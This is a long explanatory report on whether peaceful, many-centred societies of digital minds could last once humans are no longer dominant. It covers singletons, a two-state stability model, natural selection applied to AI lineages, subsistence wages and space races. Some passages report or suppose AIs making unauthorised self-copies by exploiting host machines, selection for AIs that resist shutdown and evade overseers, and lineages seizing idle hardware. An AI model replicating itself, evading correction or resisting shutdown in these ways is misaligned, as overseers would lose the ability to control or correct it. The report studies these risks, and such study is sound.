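# Would peaceful societies of digital minds with many centres of power last once humans are no longer dominant?

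## The question and the terms it needs

Digital minds are minds that run as software. Some would be uploads, also called emulations or "ems", which are software copies of particular human brains that behave as those people would. Others would be artificial intelligences with no human original. Nobody has yet uploaded a human brain, and people disagree about whether any present AI system has a mind. There is nonetheless a small literature in economics, philosophy and AI research about a future in which digital minds far outnumber people and make most of the decisions that people make now.

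Digital minds might settle into a society with many independent centres of power and little violence. Whether such a society could last for thousands or millions of years after humans lose their dominance is an open question, and any answer is speculative because no society of digital minds exists to observe. The evidence comes from formal models, analogies with biology and human history, experiments with current AI agents, and reasoning about what software makes easy or hard.

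### Minds, centres of power and force

Some works use "digital mind" more narrowly. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, reserve the term for computer systems capable of subjective experience, so that all their survey respondents would have the same kind of entity in mind. This report uses the wider meaning, which leaves open whether the software is conscious, because it asks which societies last. A program that bargains, copies itself and defends its hardware affects the balance of power in the same way whether or not it feels anything.

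"Polycentric" comes from the study of city government. In 1961 the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, described metropolitan areas as polycentric political systems. Ostrom restated their definition a decade later in *Polycentricity*: a system with many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of each other. For digital minds, a polycentric order is a society with many such centres that also share some rules.

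A society can have many digital minds without having many formally independent centres of power. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) gives an economic argument for expecting advanced AI to take the form of many agents. A single frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses use cheaper models that are good enough, which produces a decentralised economy of specialised agents. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) also predicts many interacting minds, most of them non-biological, and argues that they will need digital equivalents of courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies. Both forecasts could come true under a single ruler, because a million agents that take orders from one firm make up one centre of power, just as a million civil servants working for one government do.

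The remaining term, "non-violent", needs a broader definition for digital minds than for humans. Violence among humans mostly means damage to bodies. Software has no such body, but whoever controls a computer has extraordinary power over the minds inside it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that someone could create, imprison, mistreat, copy, manipulate or murder a digital mind entirely within a machine, where nobody outside would see. An order is non-violent if its members rarely settle disputes by force. Force includes seizing the hardware a mind runs on, and deleting, altering or copying a mind against its will.

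These acts differ from one another in ways that matter later:

- **Deletion** is the nearest thing to killing, though a backup changes the loss. A mind that someone restores from yesterday's copy has lost a day.
- **Pausing** follows from control of the hardware. It leaves no mark on the victim, but the victim's rivals keep running. If they think a thousand times faster than humans, a pause of one calendar year gives them a thousand years of experience in which to get ahead.
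- **Copying** may leave the original untouched and still ruin it. Bostrom and Shulman note that a set of copies might live off the intellectual property they embody, and that a state's wealth might consist largely of such property, so that one act of piracy could wipe it out. Stealing the software can also amount to kidnapping, since the stolen copy is itself a mind.
- **Editing** can destroy the evidence of its own wrongness, because an edited mind may approve of the edit. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind examine later changes and veto them. "Against its will" therefore has to refer to the will that the mind had before anyone touched it.

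War is also different among digital minds. An army that massacres a human population destroys most of what the country produces, but an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds and leaves the hardware running takes over its production. The number of deaths would therefore be a poor measure of violence in such a world, and machines that were all still running would not be evidence of peace.

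### How human dominance could end

Human dominance might end gradually, as people hand over one task after another and find they no longer control the result. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes a civilisation that gives artificial general intelligence (AGI, by which he means AI that can do almost all human labour better or more cheaply than humans) most of the useful work, the most important decisions and the enforcement of rules. Humans might set this up deliberately and preserve their goals in it, or they might drift into it without anyone deciding to give up control.

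A takeover would be quicker, with AI systems, or a small group of people using them, seizing power and keeping it. Humans could also hand over power voluntarily. In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo propose that humanity cede its leading position to a society of digital life forms. They argue that such a society could sustain life through a technological explosion that human society might not survive.

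The last route is for uploads to outnumber biological humans, which could happen soon after the technology exists because copying a mind takes seconds while raising a child takes decades. This matters most where votes confer power. Bostrom and Shulman observe that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either give up one-person-one-vote in its present form or regulate the production of voters.

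In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 specialists about how soon they expected digital minds. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that digital minds in the narrow, conscious sense would exist by 2050 and a 65% chance by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to support experience in principle, but they expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems. They were also asked to assume that a machine-learning system became the first digital mind by 2040. Their median estimates then implied that digital minds could match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds likely or important. Capacity for welfare also doesn't measure power, since even a billion minds would decide very little if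 they had no property or votes.

How humans lose dominance affects how power is distributed at the start. If one system takes over, it begins as the sole ruler, and a society with many centres of power would have to emerge from its collapse. If humans lose influence gradually, today's states and firms would more probably survive with digital minds running them, so the new order would inherit many centres of power and the conflicts between them. This starting point matters little if its effects fade over long periods, but it could matter more than anything else if some arrangements are impossible to leave once reached.

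### Singletons and the other end states

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton", which much of the later discussion uses. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach, and the universe could hold many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another.

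Bostrom's examples of singletons vary widely. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or an upload that enhanced itself and took over the world. It could also be a world whose advanced cultures have all come to hold the same basic values, or one where a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers has spread universally. Once enough agents obey such a code and can check on each other, the remaining agents find it in their interest to join. A singleton doesn't have to interfere much. A machine might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise remain almost undetectable to the inhabitants, who pursue their own different goals. All these singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a scramble for space that uses up its resources.

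The terms "singleton" and "polycentric order" can therefore overlap. A federation of self-governing societies under a common authority strong enough to keep the peace is both. Someone who hopes for a polycentric future and someone who predicts a singleton may have the same world in mind, and much of the apparent disagreement disappears when they say which kind of singleton they mean.

Five end states cover most of what the literature discusses:

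| End state | Who decides at the top | How disputes end | Singleton? | Polycentric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | A person, a machine or a group of copies | The ruler decides | Yes | No |
| World federation | A common authority over self-governing members | Common courts, with force in reserve | Yes, if no rival is within reach | Yes, if the members keep real independence |
| Rival blocs | A few great powers | Bargaining under threat, and sometimes war | No | Only weakly: few centres, few shared rules |
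| Many peaceful centres | Nobody | Bargaining, arbitration and shared rules | No, unless the rules enforce themselves everywhere | Yes |
| Continual war | Nobody for long | Force | No | No, for want of shared rules |

The boundaries between the rows are gradual. The hardest distinction is between a federation and a single ruler, because an authority that can defeat every internal threat can presumably also abolish its members' independence. The members' safety then depends on who controls the authority and what it wants, and a federation and a single ruler may have the same formal structure.

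Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks this is more likely true than not. He argues that human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now to regional alliances and international bodies, and that this trend points towards a singleton. Surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could make central control easier. A group with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could stop everyone else from catching up. A catastrophe might also persuade the survivors to unite, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and then the United Nations. But he notes that cryptography may make it harder to form singletons that rely on strong central control.

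The historical trend is the weakest of these supports. The largest units have been getting larger, but that could stop with a handful left, and both of the bodies that Bostrom cites left their member states sovereign. The argument from a decisive lead doesn't need the trend, but it does need a lead so large that rivals cannot close it or combine against it, and opinion is divided on whether to expect one. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of discussion notes on Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, cautions that the little space the book gives to worlds with many powers probably doesn't reflect a wider consensus, and names the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the most vocal proponent of the view that such worlds are likelier. The definition is also broad enough that a shared moral code could satisfy the hypothesis, which makes it much easier to believe than a forecast of one ruler.

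### A two-state model

An attractor is a state that a system moves towards from many starting points and returns to after small disturbances. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble rolling inside it. An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave, such as extinction. The two are easy to confuse, but the difference matters over very long periods, as a small model shows.

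Suppose that the world is always in one of two conditions: a polycentric order, or the rule of a single ruler (the top row of the table, leaving federations aside). In any century a polycentric order falls to a single ruler with probability *p*. In any century of single rule, the polycentric order re-forms with probability *q*. Let *s* be the chance that the world is polycentric in a given century. A century later that chance is

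*s*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*q*

The first term counts the orders that survived and the second counts those that re-formed. In the long run the figure stops changing, which happens when losses equal gains: *sp* = (1 − *s*)*q*. Solving for *s* gives the long-run share of time that the world spends under a polycentric order:

*s* = *q*/(*p* + *q*)

With *p* = 1% and *q* = 0.5%, the share is a third. A polycentric order lasts 100 centuries on average and single rule lasts 200, so the polycentric order is in place for an average of 100 centuries in every 300. The starting point doesn't matter in the long run, because its influence on *s* halves about every 46 centuries.

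If *q* is zero, single rule becomes absorbing, and the long-run share falls to zero for any fixed *p* above zero. The chance that a polycentric order survives *n* centuries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 1%, that is about 37% for 100 centuries and about 0.004% for 1,000. An even chance of lasting 1,000 centuries would require a *p* of about 0.07%.

So a polycentric order could survive ninety-nine crises in a hundred and still have almost no long-run future, if single rule never ends once it begins. It could also be rather fragile and yet keep returning for ever, if single rulers keep losing power. Much of the dispute about the distant future is therefore about *q*. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge, which would mean *q* = 0. But a polycentric order could also be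 the absorbing state. If it could bring *p* to zero while *q* stayed positive, every spell of single rule would eventually lead into it.

The model leaves out much, including rival blocs, continual war and extinction. Adding extinction as a third, absorbing state would drive both shares to zero. The model also holds *p* and *q* constant, but the risk of collapse might fall as an order matures. That would change the long-run result, and it matters for whether anyone can make an order permanent.

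How long a society lasts can also be measured either in calendar time or in the time its digital minds experience. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and expropriations kept their historical frequency but were timed by digital experience, a person would have to live through an implausible number of them in one ordinary lifespan. If digital minds ran a thousand times faster than human brains, to use an illustrative figure, one calendar century would hold 1,000 centuries of their experience. If the 1% risk applied to each experienced century, a polycentric order would have a 0.004% chance of surviving the calendar century. Not every cause of collapse would speed up that much, since factories and armies still have to move matter. But the example shows why Bostrom and Shulman think human security would require an "ultra-stable peace", far beyond anything in the historical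 record.

### Structure, peace and values

People often treat three questions as one: whether the society keeps many independent centres of power with no single ruler, whether it stays peaceful, and whether its members keep the values they began with. The answer to any one of them can be yes while the answers to the other two are no.

Rival powers might fight every generation for a million years without any of them conquering the rest. This would count as an unbroken success in the two-state model, though nobody would have any peace. A single ruler with no challengers might preside over a world without war, where peace lasted but plurality had gone. A less familiar possibility is that every border and treaty survives while the minds themselves change into something else. Assadi imagines digital minds under uncontrolled competition evolving towards greater focus and commitment to work, or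 more fear of underperforming. In an extreme case, which he takes from Bostrom, they might perhaps lose consciousness because it gives no competitive advantage. That would be one kind of what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition has led to a world that almost no one would have chosen.

The goals can also conflict. Bostrom lists several ways in which a world of many states limits the damage when one of them goes bad: competitors overtake it, neighbours invade, people emigrate, better ideas spread to it, and more successful societies serve as an example. A single world order lacks these correctives unless it deliberately maintains internal diversity. A non-violent polycentric order gives up invasion but can keep the rest. However, a mind can emigrate only if it can leave the hardware it runs on, and its host may be able to prevent that. Competition corrects bad societies only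 by penalising those that fall behind, and it also penalises a society that keeps a value that puts it at a disadvantage when its rivals have dropped that value. An order that fully protected its members from competition would therefore protect the bad ones too.

### Who works on the question

Few people work on this question, and they come from several fields. Bostrom, Shulman and Hanson have written about societies of digital minds for many years. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists preventing autocracy after AGI among the ways to keep civilisation's options open. The closest thing to a regular meeting is a series of workshops on what might follow AGI. According to an attendee's notes (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*), David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised the first, on 14 July 2025. At that workshop,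 Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that technological competition can push states to treat their own citizens worse. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which an equilibrium preserves the citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as a contest between only two states.

Duvenaud, who holds a chair at the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, said in the institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that there was "still basically no plan or positive vision out there". He said nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible course of events in which the world respects human interests after AGI. He also wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. He was discussing what would happen to humans. Digital minds might still keep the peace among themselves, even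 in a world where people were no longer useful.

The organisers scheduled a second workshop for 3 December 2025 in San Diego. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* included a talk by Beren Millidge on when competition leads to recognisable values. They planned a third for 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists its themes as political economy, the role of AIs in society, and cultural and moral change. Its questions include whether any equilibrium preserves human values that confer no competitive advantage.

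## Whether natural selection applies to digital minds

Competition changes a society in the long run only if it makes some kinds of mind more common and others rarer. Natural selection is the best-understood way for that to happen, and it doesn't require genes. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), some variants survive and reproduce more than others (differences in reproduction), and offspring tend to share their parents' success or failure (inheritance). The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, call this a minimal definition, because a population can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

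### The Price equation

In the same year George Price published an equation that divides evolutionary change into two parts. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, stresses that it contains no reference to genetics or biology:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Take a population of digital minds, some of which are eager to copy themselves:

- *z* is a mind's score on the trait, say 1 if it copies itself whenever it can and 0 if it does so only on request. *z̄* is the population's average score, and Δ*z̄* is the change in that average over one cycle of copying.
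- *w* is the number of successors a mind leaves, counting itself if it is still running. *w̄* is the average of *w*.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of the two. It is positive when minds with higher scores leave more successors, and this term is what biologists usually mean by selection.
- Δ*z* is the difference between a mind's score and the average score of its successors. E is the average over all the minds at the start of the cycle. The last term therefore measures what happens between parent and successor, such as copying errors, learning or editing.

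Suppose that half the minds are eager copiers and leave 1.2 successors each, while the others leave 1. Then *w̄* is 1.1, the covariance is 0.05, and selection raises the eager share from 50% to about 54.5%. If the copies are exact, the last term is zero, so this is the total change. If an overseer instead edits the eagerness out of one in ten of the eager copiers' successors, the last term is about −5.5 percentage points, and the eager share falls from 50% to 49.1%.

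The equation is true of any population, so it can't show that selection matters. It separates two questions that people often treat as one: whether some minds leave more successors than others, and whether anything changes those successors before they copy themselves.

### How software changes the conditions

Living things vary partly because copying occasionally goes wrong. Boudry and Friederich cite a rate of at most about one mutation per ten billion base pairs copied in the cells of complex organisms. Computers with error-correcting storage could make accidental mutation rarer still. A lineage of exact copies would never improve by chance, but it could still displace lineages that copied themselves more slowly. Boudry and Friederich consider most computer viruses a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because, although some spread faster than others, mutation produces no new variants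 for selection to act on.

*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) claims that modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation, since many models are single, monolithic entities. That fairly describes one model, but a society would contain many minds, and they would differ through experience even if they began as copies. Two copies of an upload that spend a year in different jobs will have different memories and habits. Any copy made afterwards inherits these by default, whereas what an animal learns is mostly not passed on through its genes.

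Deliberate redesign is a larger departure from biology. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare it with selection in a simple model. Each individual inherits a probability *f* of choosing action *a* over action *b*. In each generation the environment rewards *a* with probability *p* and otherwise rewards *b*. Individuals that chose the rewarded action leave *m* offspring, and the rest leave none. The expected logarithmic growth of the lineage is

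log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

which is highest when *f* equals *p*. A lineage whose members all choose *a* dies out the first time the environment rewards *b*, so identical behaviour is dangerous even when it is usually right.

If *p* is 60% and a lineage splits evenly between the actions, it gives up about 2% of its growth each generation. Selection can correct this only as better-adapted lineages multiply. A better-adapted lineage that started as one in a million would need about 690 generations on average to catch up, and Lo and Zhao show that the wait can be arbitrarily long if the best variant starts out rare enough. When individuals can pass on what they learn, the wait no longer depends on how rare the best variant was at first. Adaptation is faster still when they generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best, if they learn effectively enough.

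The weak point is the test individuals use to judge their variants. If the test has the wrong target, which in this model means one that is bad for growth, generating more variants takes them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly, because it acts on actual growth. If a lineage redesigned itself to be generous and grew more slowly as a result, that would count as a mistake in the model, and selection would shrink the lineage's share of the population. Redesign can therefore produce most of the change in a population while selection still determines which self-redesigning lineages remain.

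Digital minds can also restore earlier versions of themselves. A society with an archive could revive a lineage that was displaced a thousand years ago, whereas an extinct species stays extinct. It could also reset its members to earlier states every decade, undoing any changes since. However, someone with hardware has to decide to run the archived minds, and a lineage that has displaced its rivals has little reason to revive them. Resets also affect only the minds that submit to them.

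Beren Millidge points out that AIs might share learned weights and other pieces of "mind information". He compares this to horizontal gene transfer, in which bacteria acquire genes from neighbours as well as from parents, and thinks it could make populations change rapidly and grow more alike. Boudry and Friederich argue that such sharing weakens selection because it mixes lines of descent. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, with the AI researcher Luc Steels, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. According to an account of their work in Stuff, an AI that could find and incorporate the code it needed wouldn't have to wait for the right mutation.

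Both views can be right, because competition shifts from minds to the modules within them. If every lineage adopts a useful module, none gains a lasting advantage from it and none is displaced. But modules now compete for places in minds, and a module that minds readily adopt can spread whether or not it benefits them.

### What selection would act on

Whether selection threatens an order with many centres of power depends on what is competing. A lineage, meaning all the descendants of one original, is a better candidate than an individual copy, because lineages differ from one another and can keep their differences for a long time. Identical copies have no differences for selection to act on, and one copy may willingly give way to another that carries the same information.

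Firms and states could also be the competitors. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, and they show that it can be hard to tell which competitor has won. Microsoft ended support for Internet Explorer in 2022 in favour of its newer browser, Edge, which now runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Internet Explorer died out, but Microsoft survived, and the code behind Chrome spread to a second firm's product. Values can also spread without anyone copying a whole mind, through persuasion or editing, even when they harm those who hold them. Hendrycks cites Nazism, which passed from person to person and led to the deaths of millions of the Germans its followers claimed to serve.

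In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in present AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. Selection might act on whole digital minds if they owned their hardware and controlled their own copying. It might also act on groups of minds. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* discusses transitions in which a new, higher-level unit of selection emerges, as happened when single cells became parts of bodies. A firm that controlled all the copying of its minds would be such a unit. Unlike selection among the minds inside a firm, selection among firms can reduce the number of firms to one.

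### How fast a small advantage spreads

Imagine that a lineage begins as one mind in a million and grows 1% faster than the rest of the population in each cycle of copying. After *n* cycles, the ratio of its numbers to everyone else's has grown by a factor of 1.01^*n*. The numbers are equal when that factor reaches a million:

*n* = ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.01) ≈ 13.8/0.00995 ≈ 1,390

If a cycle takes a day, the lineage grows to half the population in under four years. For the first half of that time, it makes up less than 0.1% of the population, so its rivals might not notice it. If it keeps the same advantage for another 1,390 cycles after reaching half, its rivals combined fall to one in a million. A human lineage with the same advantage, at 25 years to a generation, would need about 35,000 years to reach half the population.

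The time depends heavily on the size of the advantage and the length of the cycle:

| Advantage per cycle | Cycles to equal numbers | If a cycle takes an hour | If it takes a day | If it takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 19 months | 38 years | 13,800 years |
| 1% | 1,390 | 58 days | 3.8 years | 1,390 years |
| 10% | 145 | 6 days | 5 months | 145 years |

The lineage in this example outgrows the others without using force. If numbers bring votes, income or hardware, a peaceful society that had many centres of power ends up with one. This outcome depends on whether the lineage keeps its advantage as it grows. A lineage of excellent accountants, for example, gains less from each new copy once there are plenty of accountants. If every lineage does best when it is rare, many can coexist indefinitely.

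Chance also affects whether a variant spreads. By a standard result in population genetics, a variant with a 1% advantage that starts in a single individual has only about a 2% chance of establishing itself if numbers of offspring vary at random. Most such variants vanish early. But if one in a million individuals in a population of a billion have the variant at the start, it begins with a thousand carriers and is unlikely to die out by chance.

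### The case for strong selection

Hendrycks thinks that AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection almost regardless of how people build them. He expects there to be many different AIs, because companies, armies and individuals want specialised agents, and groups of specialists outperform groups of generalists. Inheritance requires only that each version resembles the one before, and even a model that developers train from scratch will reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments. Some AIs will reproduce more than others because users and developers copy or imitate the ones that work best, or appear to.

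Hendrycks argues that once the conditions for natural selection hold, evolution by selection is certain and only its intensity is in question. He expects selection to be intense if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many varied AIs, or if economic and international competition is fierce. AI generations could take minutes, so millions or billions could pass in one human lifetime. He doesn't think human choice would do much to prevent selection, because competition forces companies to choose the AIs that will keep them competitive. He therefore considers nearly all industrial AI development to be natural selection already.

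He concludes that the most influential AIs will be selfish, meaning that their behaviour will spread their own information, often at others' expense, whatever they intend. But he often counts an AI as selfish if it is altruistic towards other AIs and not towards humans, so his conclusion could be true of a world where digital minds live together in peace and humans fare badly. He also allows that seeking power can reduce an agent's success, since one that hoards resources may do worse than one that shares them with its offspring. Strong selection would make it hard for a society to stay as it is, but it doesn't by itself imply violence.

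### Domesticated and feral minds

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets these conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders kill aggressive dogs or prevent them from reproducing. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Breeders decide which domesticated animals leave descendants, so the animals come to suit the breeders' purposes, whether good or bad. An army, for example, could breed AIs for lethality. Animals that regain control of their own reproduction have "gone feral", and blind selection takes over again.

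Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition between firms necessarily makes a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish accidents. They do agree with Hendrycks that if superintelligent AIs reproduced without supervision and competed for resources over many generations, the AIs could become dominating creatures that resist anyone who tries to switch them off.

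Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept much of this framework. According to The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. But they are less confident that breeding will work. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeders can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems in experiments have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited weaknesses in host machines to make unauthorised copies.

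Boudry answers that dog breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He also argues that a deployed language model gains no descendants by deceiving people, so deception has no feedback loop through which it could evolve. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague to enforce. They argue that regulators would need measurable thresholds to tell when a system had become able to evolve.

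Boudry is more convincing in this exchange about present systems, since being able to copy themselves does not mean they have already undergone selection. But his reassurance depends on there being a breeder, and in all these examples the breeders are human. Boudry and Friederich also consider what would happen without human breeders. They suggest that very intelligent AIs would plan their own evolution, and ask why such minds would submit to a blind and bumbling process.

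But each lineage could plan its own future without anyone planning the population's. If ten thousand lineages design their successors with perfect foresight, and only some aim for growth, those lineages will still outnumber the others. The covariance in the Price equation is positive however intelligently each lineage chose. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that market competition can produce results that none of the participants intended. The airlines avoided such a result because regulators and courts stood outside the competition. A society of digital minds could domesticate itself only if a single ruler, or many centres enforcing shared rules, had some control over copying by all its members.

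### A society that stops replicating

Yamakawa and Matsuo propose that humanity cede its leading position to digital life forms. Yamakawa thinks a society of these life forms could remove the main source of conflict. In his account, life on Earth depends on exponential self-replication. Nearly identical individuals multiply for as long as resources allow, and each adapts to its own surroundings for its own benefit. He argues that organisms live this way because they can preserve their genetic information only by duplicating whole individuals, and because intelligent individuals pursue their own survival. The growing populations fight over finite resources, and with sufficiently powerful technology the fighting could destroy all life on Earth.

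Digital life forms would not have to live like this. A file can preserve a mind's design even when the mind isn't running, and a stopped mind can restart from its saved state. The society could keep most of its members dormant and activate only those it needed. To gain a new ability, it could design a suitable mind from a shared library instead of multiplying the minds it had. Yamakawa also expects reliable digital communication to let very different minds understand one another, which would remove one reason why animals favour their own kind. With ample computing power, the society could coordinate its members for the common good. It would use few resources and have few reasons to fight.

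This shows that digital minds could do without exponential replication, but not that all of them would. Yamakawa assumes that the members share survival as a common goal and accept an overall plan for resources, and he limits his claim to a properly designed society. He himself writes that thrift cannot become the majority trait among organisms because greedier rivals overwhelm thrifty groups. Better storage does not protect a thrifty digital society from such rivals, and he does not explain what would stop a single lineage that kept replicating.

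If most minds go dormant to save resources, that might even help a lineage that keeps expanding. In a crowded society the lineage has to displace others to grow, but a mostly dormant society leaves hardware idle. If the lineage could seize idle machines and double its numbers every day, it would go from a millionth of the population to matching the rest in 20 days, compared with nearly four years at a 1% daily advantage. The dormant majority couldn't object unless somebody woke it. A cautious mind might therefore refuse to go dormant, since it would depend on those still running to keep their promise to wake it.

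Yamakawa wants some groups to stay active and respond to changes in the environment. These groups could presumably also watch for unauthorised copying, but peace would then depend on them and on whatever stopped them from copying themselves.

### When selection would be weak, slow or absent

Selection would be absent if every mind left the same number of successors. A fixed stock of hardware with secure ownership could bring this about. If each mind keeps its own machine for ever and nobody builds more, *w* is 1 for every mind and the covariance is zero. A rule that shared out new hardware without regard to past growth would have a similar effect. Both arrangements fail if some minds can buy, seize or build hardware outside the rules.

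Correction can also cancel selection. A rare variant that grows faster than the rest by a fraction *s* per cycle cannot spread if overseers revert more than *s*/(1 + *s*) of each new generation. For a 1% advantage, that is about one mind in 101. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his co-authors want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete", which is far more than this calculation requires for a small advantage. But overseers must catch more than half of a lineage that doubles each cycle. The calculation also assumes that every member is equally easy to catch, whereas Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that the replicators best at evading destruction are the ones that go on to reproduce. Even overseers who catch 99 in 100 today may therefore be selecting for minds that are harder to catch.

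Selection would be weak if success depended mostly on luck, or if the environment changed so often that no trait stayed useful for long. If minds widely exchanged parts, selection would be weaker among minds but stronger among the modules they exchanged. Selection would be slow if copying were rare. If a society enforced a limit of one copying cycle per century, a lineage with a 1% advantage would need about 139,000 years to grow from one in a million to equal numbers with its rivals. That would give the rivals ample time to notice and respond, but it is short compared with the millions of years that a lasting order would have to cover.

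## What unrestrained competition selects for

Where selection operates among digital minds, the long-run result depends on which traits help a mind leave more copies. Willingness to work hard is an obvious candidate, and it might crowd out nearly everything else because of the economics of copying.

### Wages and the cost of running a mind

Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and *The Age of Em* (2016) that competition would push the wages of uploads down to roughly the cost of the hardware, energy and upkeep needed to run them. If an upload earns more than that, the upload or an investor can profit by running another copy. Each extra copy competes for the same jobs and lowers the wage, until further copying is no longer profitable. The economist Thomas Malthus described a similar process in human populations, where higher incomes let people raise more children until population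 growth had used up the gain.

Some made-up numbers show how fast this could happen. Suppose wages start at 100 times the running cost and halve whenever the number of workers quadruples. The workforce then has to grow 10,000-fold before wages fall to the running cost. If it doubles every month, that takes about 13 months. A human population that doubled every 25 years would need about 330 years. If just one upload in a thousand is willing to copy itself, wages reach the same level only about ten months later. Wages can stay high only if something limits copying, or while demand for labour grows faster than people can make copies.

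Low wages matter for selection because minds that earn them can't afford expensive habits. A mind that earns 100 times its running cost could be idle 99% of the time and still cover that cost. If its wage only just covers the cost, taking one day off in five leaves it 20% short, and its host may switch it off. In *Consciousness and Competition*, an episode of the podcast ForeCast, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares this to a company that gives its staff only as much holiday as makes them most productive, and gives none once it can build minds that don't need it.

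Minds that own property don't depend on wages, but they face a slower version of the same pressure. If two owners start with equal wealth and each earn a 10% annual return, and one reinvests all of the return while the other spends half of it, the first will be about 105 times richer after a century.

Hanson doesn't regard this world as a catastrophe, since he thinks minds on subsistence wages could still find their lives worth living. The prediction of subsistence wages looks odd today because incomes have risen for two centuries. Assadi replies that income per head must eventually stop rising if fixed resources can yield only limited wealth. Population growth could then push it back to subsistence, making the industrial era a brief exception.

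### What a mind could lose

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways unrestrained competition could destroy the things people value most. In one, uploads replace more and more of their mental functions with modules they buy. A specialist firm sells a module that does arithmetic better than an upload's own simulated neurons, and later firms sell modules for planning or negotiation. Uploads that keep using their own neurons for these tasks fall behind. The economy could end up highly complex and intelligent with nobody conscious in it.

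In the other scenario, minds give up leisure. Bostrom suggests that humour, art and dancing may have evolved partly as displays, because only a healthy and clever animal can be good at them. Digital minds could prove their quality with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them, and the displays would then be a waste. Bostrom concludes that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy to control evolution could prevent these outcomes, and he thinks this would take a singleton.

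Neither scenario follows from competition alone. Competition removes a trait only if a mind can function without it and benefits from losing it. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, no cheaper unconscious version could replace it. Competition is more likely to remove leisure, because leisure takes up time on hardware that somebody has to pay for.

### A race across space

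In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson argued that expansion into space would create its own selection pressure, even though a crowded population could move somewhere empty. Nothing travels faster than light, so colonists already travelling near that limit have little chance of catching up if they fall behind the frontier. At each stop, colonists choose how long to stay, how many ships to launch next and how fast to send them. Those whose choices favour speed reach the next empty stars first. After enough stops, the whole frontier descends from colonists who always put speed first, whatever the original settlers wanted.

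A small difference in speed is enough to decide which colonists get the stars along a route. If one wave travels 1% faster than another, the slower wave is nearly 10,000 light years behind by the time the faster one has covered a million, and it finds every star taken. The "burning" in Hanson's title refers to the resources that such a race could consume, as each party uses what it finds to reach the next place sooner. How much is lost depends on how much extra speed a coloniser can gain by being wasteful, and on whether latecomers can seize what the leaders have claimed.

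### Races that a bargain can stop

Carlsmith gave a talk called *Can Goodness Compete?* at the first post-AGI workshop in July 2025. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, he asked whether cooperative strategies can survive against agents that maximise replication and resource consumption. His answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of competition.

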